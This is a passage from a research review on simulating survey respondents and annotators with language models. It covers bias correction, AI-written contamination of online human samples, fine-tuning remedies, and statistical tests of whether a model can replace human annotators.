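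Correcting an estimate doesn't change the simulated data, which matters most for text. If 42% of simulated posts contain "I" and the correct figure is 62%, a researcher can estimate the correct figure from a sample of real posts, but the simulated posts stay the same. A second researcher who uses those simulated posts to study tone, or to train another model, gets the uncorrected register.

The correction can also make estimates for a minority worse. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 13 points among most people but understates it by 20 points in a minority that makes up 3% of the population. The overall correction is minus 12 points, which is right for the population as a whole, but applying it to the minority would increase the error there from 20 points to 32. A sample of 400 people would include only about 12 from the minority, and the average of 12 yes-or-no answers has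 a standard error of about 14 points.

For the same reason, a correction measured in one population may not suit another. Wang and colleagues estimated corrections from participants in one American political study and applied them to another American sample. They describe the result as agreement with the first sample rather than accuracy in the second, which had never answered the questions. Applying one country's correction to another is presumably even riskier.

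### When the human sample contains model answers

All of these methods assume that participants answer for themselves, but some online participants now use a language model to do it.

Estimates of how many participants use models to write their answers vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw evidently model-written responses in up to 45% of submissions. Some summarised the instructions at length, and one contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), Westwood (2025) found that over a third of respondents on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using models to write open-ended answers. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) found that only 6% of participants in a German survey reported using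 AI to answer, and cites another recent study with a low figure for Prolific.

Some of this variation probably reflects the type of question, since using a model saves more effort on a paragraph than on a tick box. The lower figures also depend on respondents honestly reporting that they used a model. Westwood built AI agents that passed 99.8% of conventional attention checks, and someone who leaves a whole survey to such an agent won't personally answer a question about AI use.

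In the rent-cap example, suppose 10% of the 400 respondents had submitted a model's answers, and those answers averaged 0.60, like the simulation's. The human average would rise from 0.48 to 0.492, and the corrected estimate from 0.50 to 0.512. If 45% had done so, the corrected estimate would be 0.554, and the correction would have removed only 55% of the simulation's error. If their answers also matched the simulated ones person by person, the differences between the two sets of answers would vary less, and the wrong estimate would look more precise.

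Contamination is an even bigger problem when measuring register. If participants paste in model-written paragraphs, the "human" text becomes more formal and more uniform, and a comparison with simulated text may show no artefact. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned their human comparison for metaphors about time because they suspected this kind of contamination. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 participants on two platforms, recommends telling participants explicitly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, recording their keystrokes, and including open-ended attention checks. Text written before these models existed is probably a safer comparison, although people may have changed how they write since then.

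### How the other remedies compare

Researchers have tried to improve the simulated answers as well as correct the results. Each row of this table compares a simulation with and without a remedy, but the measures differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Remedy | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an earlier survey wave (Bafna and colleagues) | Correlation for ranking questions by spread: 0.31 → 0.43 or 0.44 | Correlation for ranking by average: 0.71 → 0.64 or 0.69 |
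| Fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers (Ahn and colleagues) | Standard deviation: 63% → 93% of the human level | Typical error in a question's average: 8.6 → 20.3 points out of 100 |
| Asking for percentages (Grief-Albert and colleagues) | Distance from human answers: 0.37–0.46 → 0.19–0.29 | Gives no individual answers |
| Using base models (Grief-Albert and colleagues) | Distance from human answers: 0.37–0.46 → 0.25–0.27 | 13% to 21% of replies unusable |
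| Full survey history instead of demographics (Ahn and colleagues) | Variation between people explained: 2.2% → 4.4% | Still less accurate than the item mean |
| Weighted correction with 100 human answers (Krsteski and colleagues) | Error in the average: 56% → 4% | Simulated answers unchanged |

Fine-tuning brought the spread of the digital twins' answers close to that of human answers, but it made the twins worse at representing particular people. The share of variation they explained through people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. A researcher who checked only the variance ratio would have missed this decline and judged the fine-tuning a success.

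Richer personas help only a little. The survey history contained some of the missing information. When Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records, it explained 9.0% of the variation between people, twice as much as the language model. However, the regression learned from other participants' answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question wouldn't have.

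How a remedy is implemented can matter as much as which remedy is chosen. Choi and colleagues measured how well each simulated person matched a real one at telling true claims from false ones. Asking about one claim at a time, instead of all 36 at once, raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.31 without using any human answers. Fine-tuning a model on data from the 74 people gave a correlation of 0.17 when the model wrote its answers as text, but 0.37 when an added classifier chose among the answer options.

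The same human data can't usefully serve for both fine-tuning and correction. A model that has memorised the answers of 74 people will predict those answers perfectly, so the measured error is zero and the correction does nothing. The researcher has to divide the sample, and Krsteski and colleagues found that, for estimating averages, most of it should go to the correction. Researchers who want realistic text have no such correction, and fine-tuning on real posts is among the few remedies that have brought simulated writing closer to human style.

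### When can a model replace an annotator?

For labels, the practical question is usually whether a model can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
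3. Count a win for the model if its share of such successes is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In tests on ten datasets, at least one of six models passed on nine, with some choice of prompt.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and recalculates agreement across the panel. If *α* is the agreement among humans (Krippendorff's alpha), the model passes when the mixed panel's agreement is reliably above

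$$\alpha - 0.1\,(1-\alpha).$$

When human agreement is 0.6, the limit is 0.56. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators agree too little for a model to preserve their agreement. That threshold would rule out the parliamentary rhetoric task that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, where agreement was −0.02.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations (35%) passed with a standard prompt and 95 (47%) passed with the best prompt for each. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a researcher with one prompt, since trying several gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the model will pass on another.

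Neither test protects minority standards. In the example of ten posts labelled by five people, Dev and Eli found jokes about immigrants offensive, and the model's label always matched the majority's. Leaving aside statistical significance, which ten posts can't establish, the model ties with Ana, Ben and Cleo on every post. It does better than Dev and Eli on the four jokes because its label matches those of more of the remaining annotators. It therefore wins against all five people. In the newer test with panels of three, replacing a person's label with the model's never reduces the number of pairs that agree on a post, and increases it when the replaced label was the panel's only "offensive" for a joke.

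Both papers acknowledge this limit and propose variants for subjective tasks. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators, such as a demographic group. The researcher then needs to know each annotator's group and have at least three labels per item from every group. Dev and Eli are only two people, and they may share a standard rather than a demographic category, so even this version could miss them.
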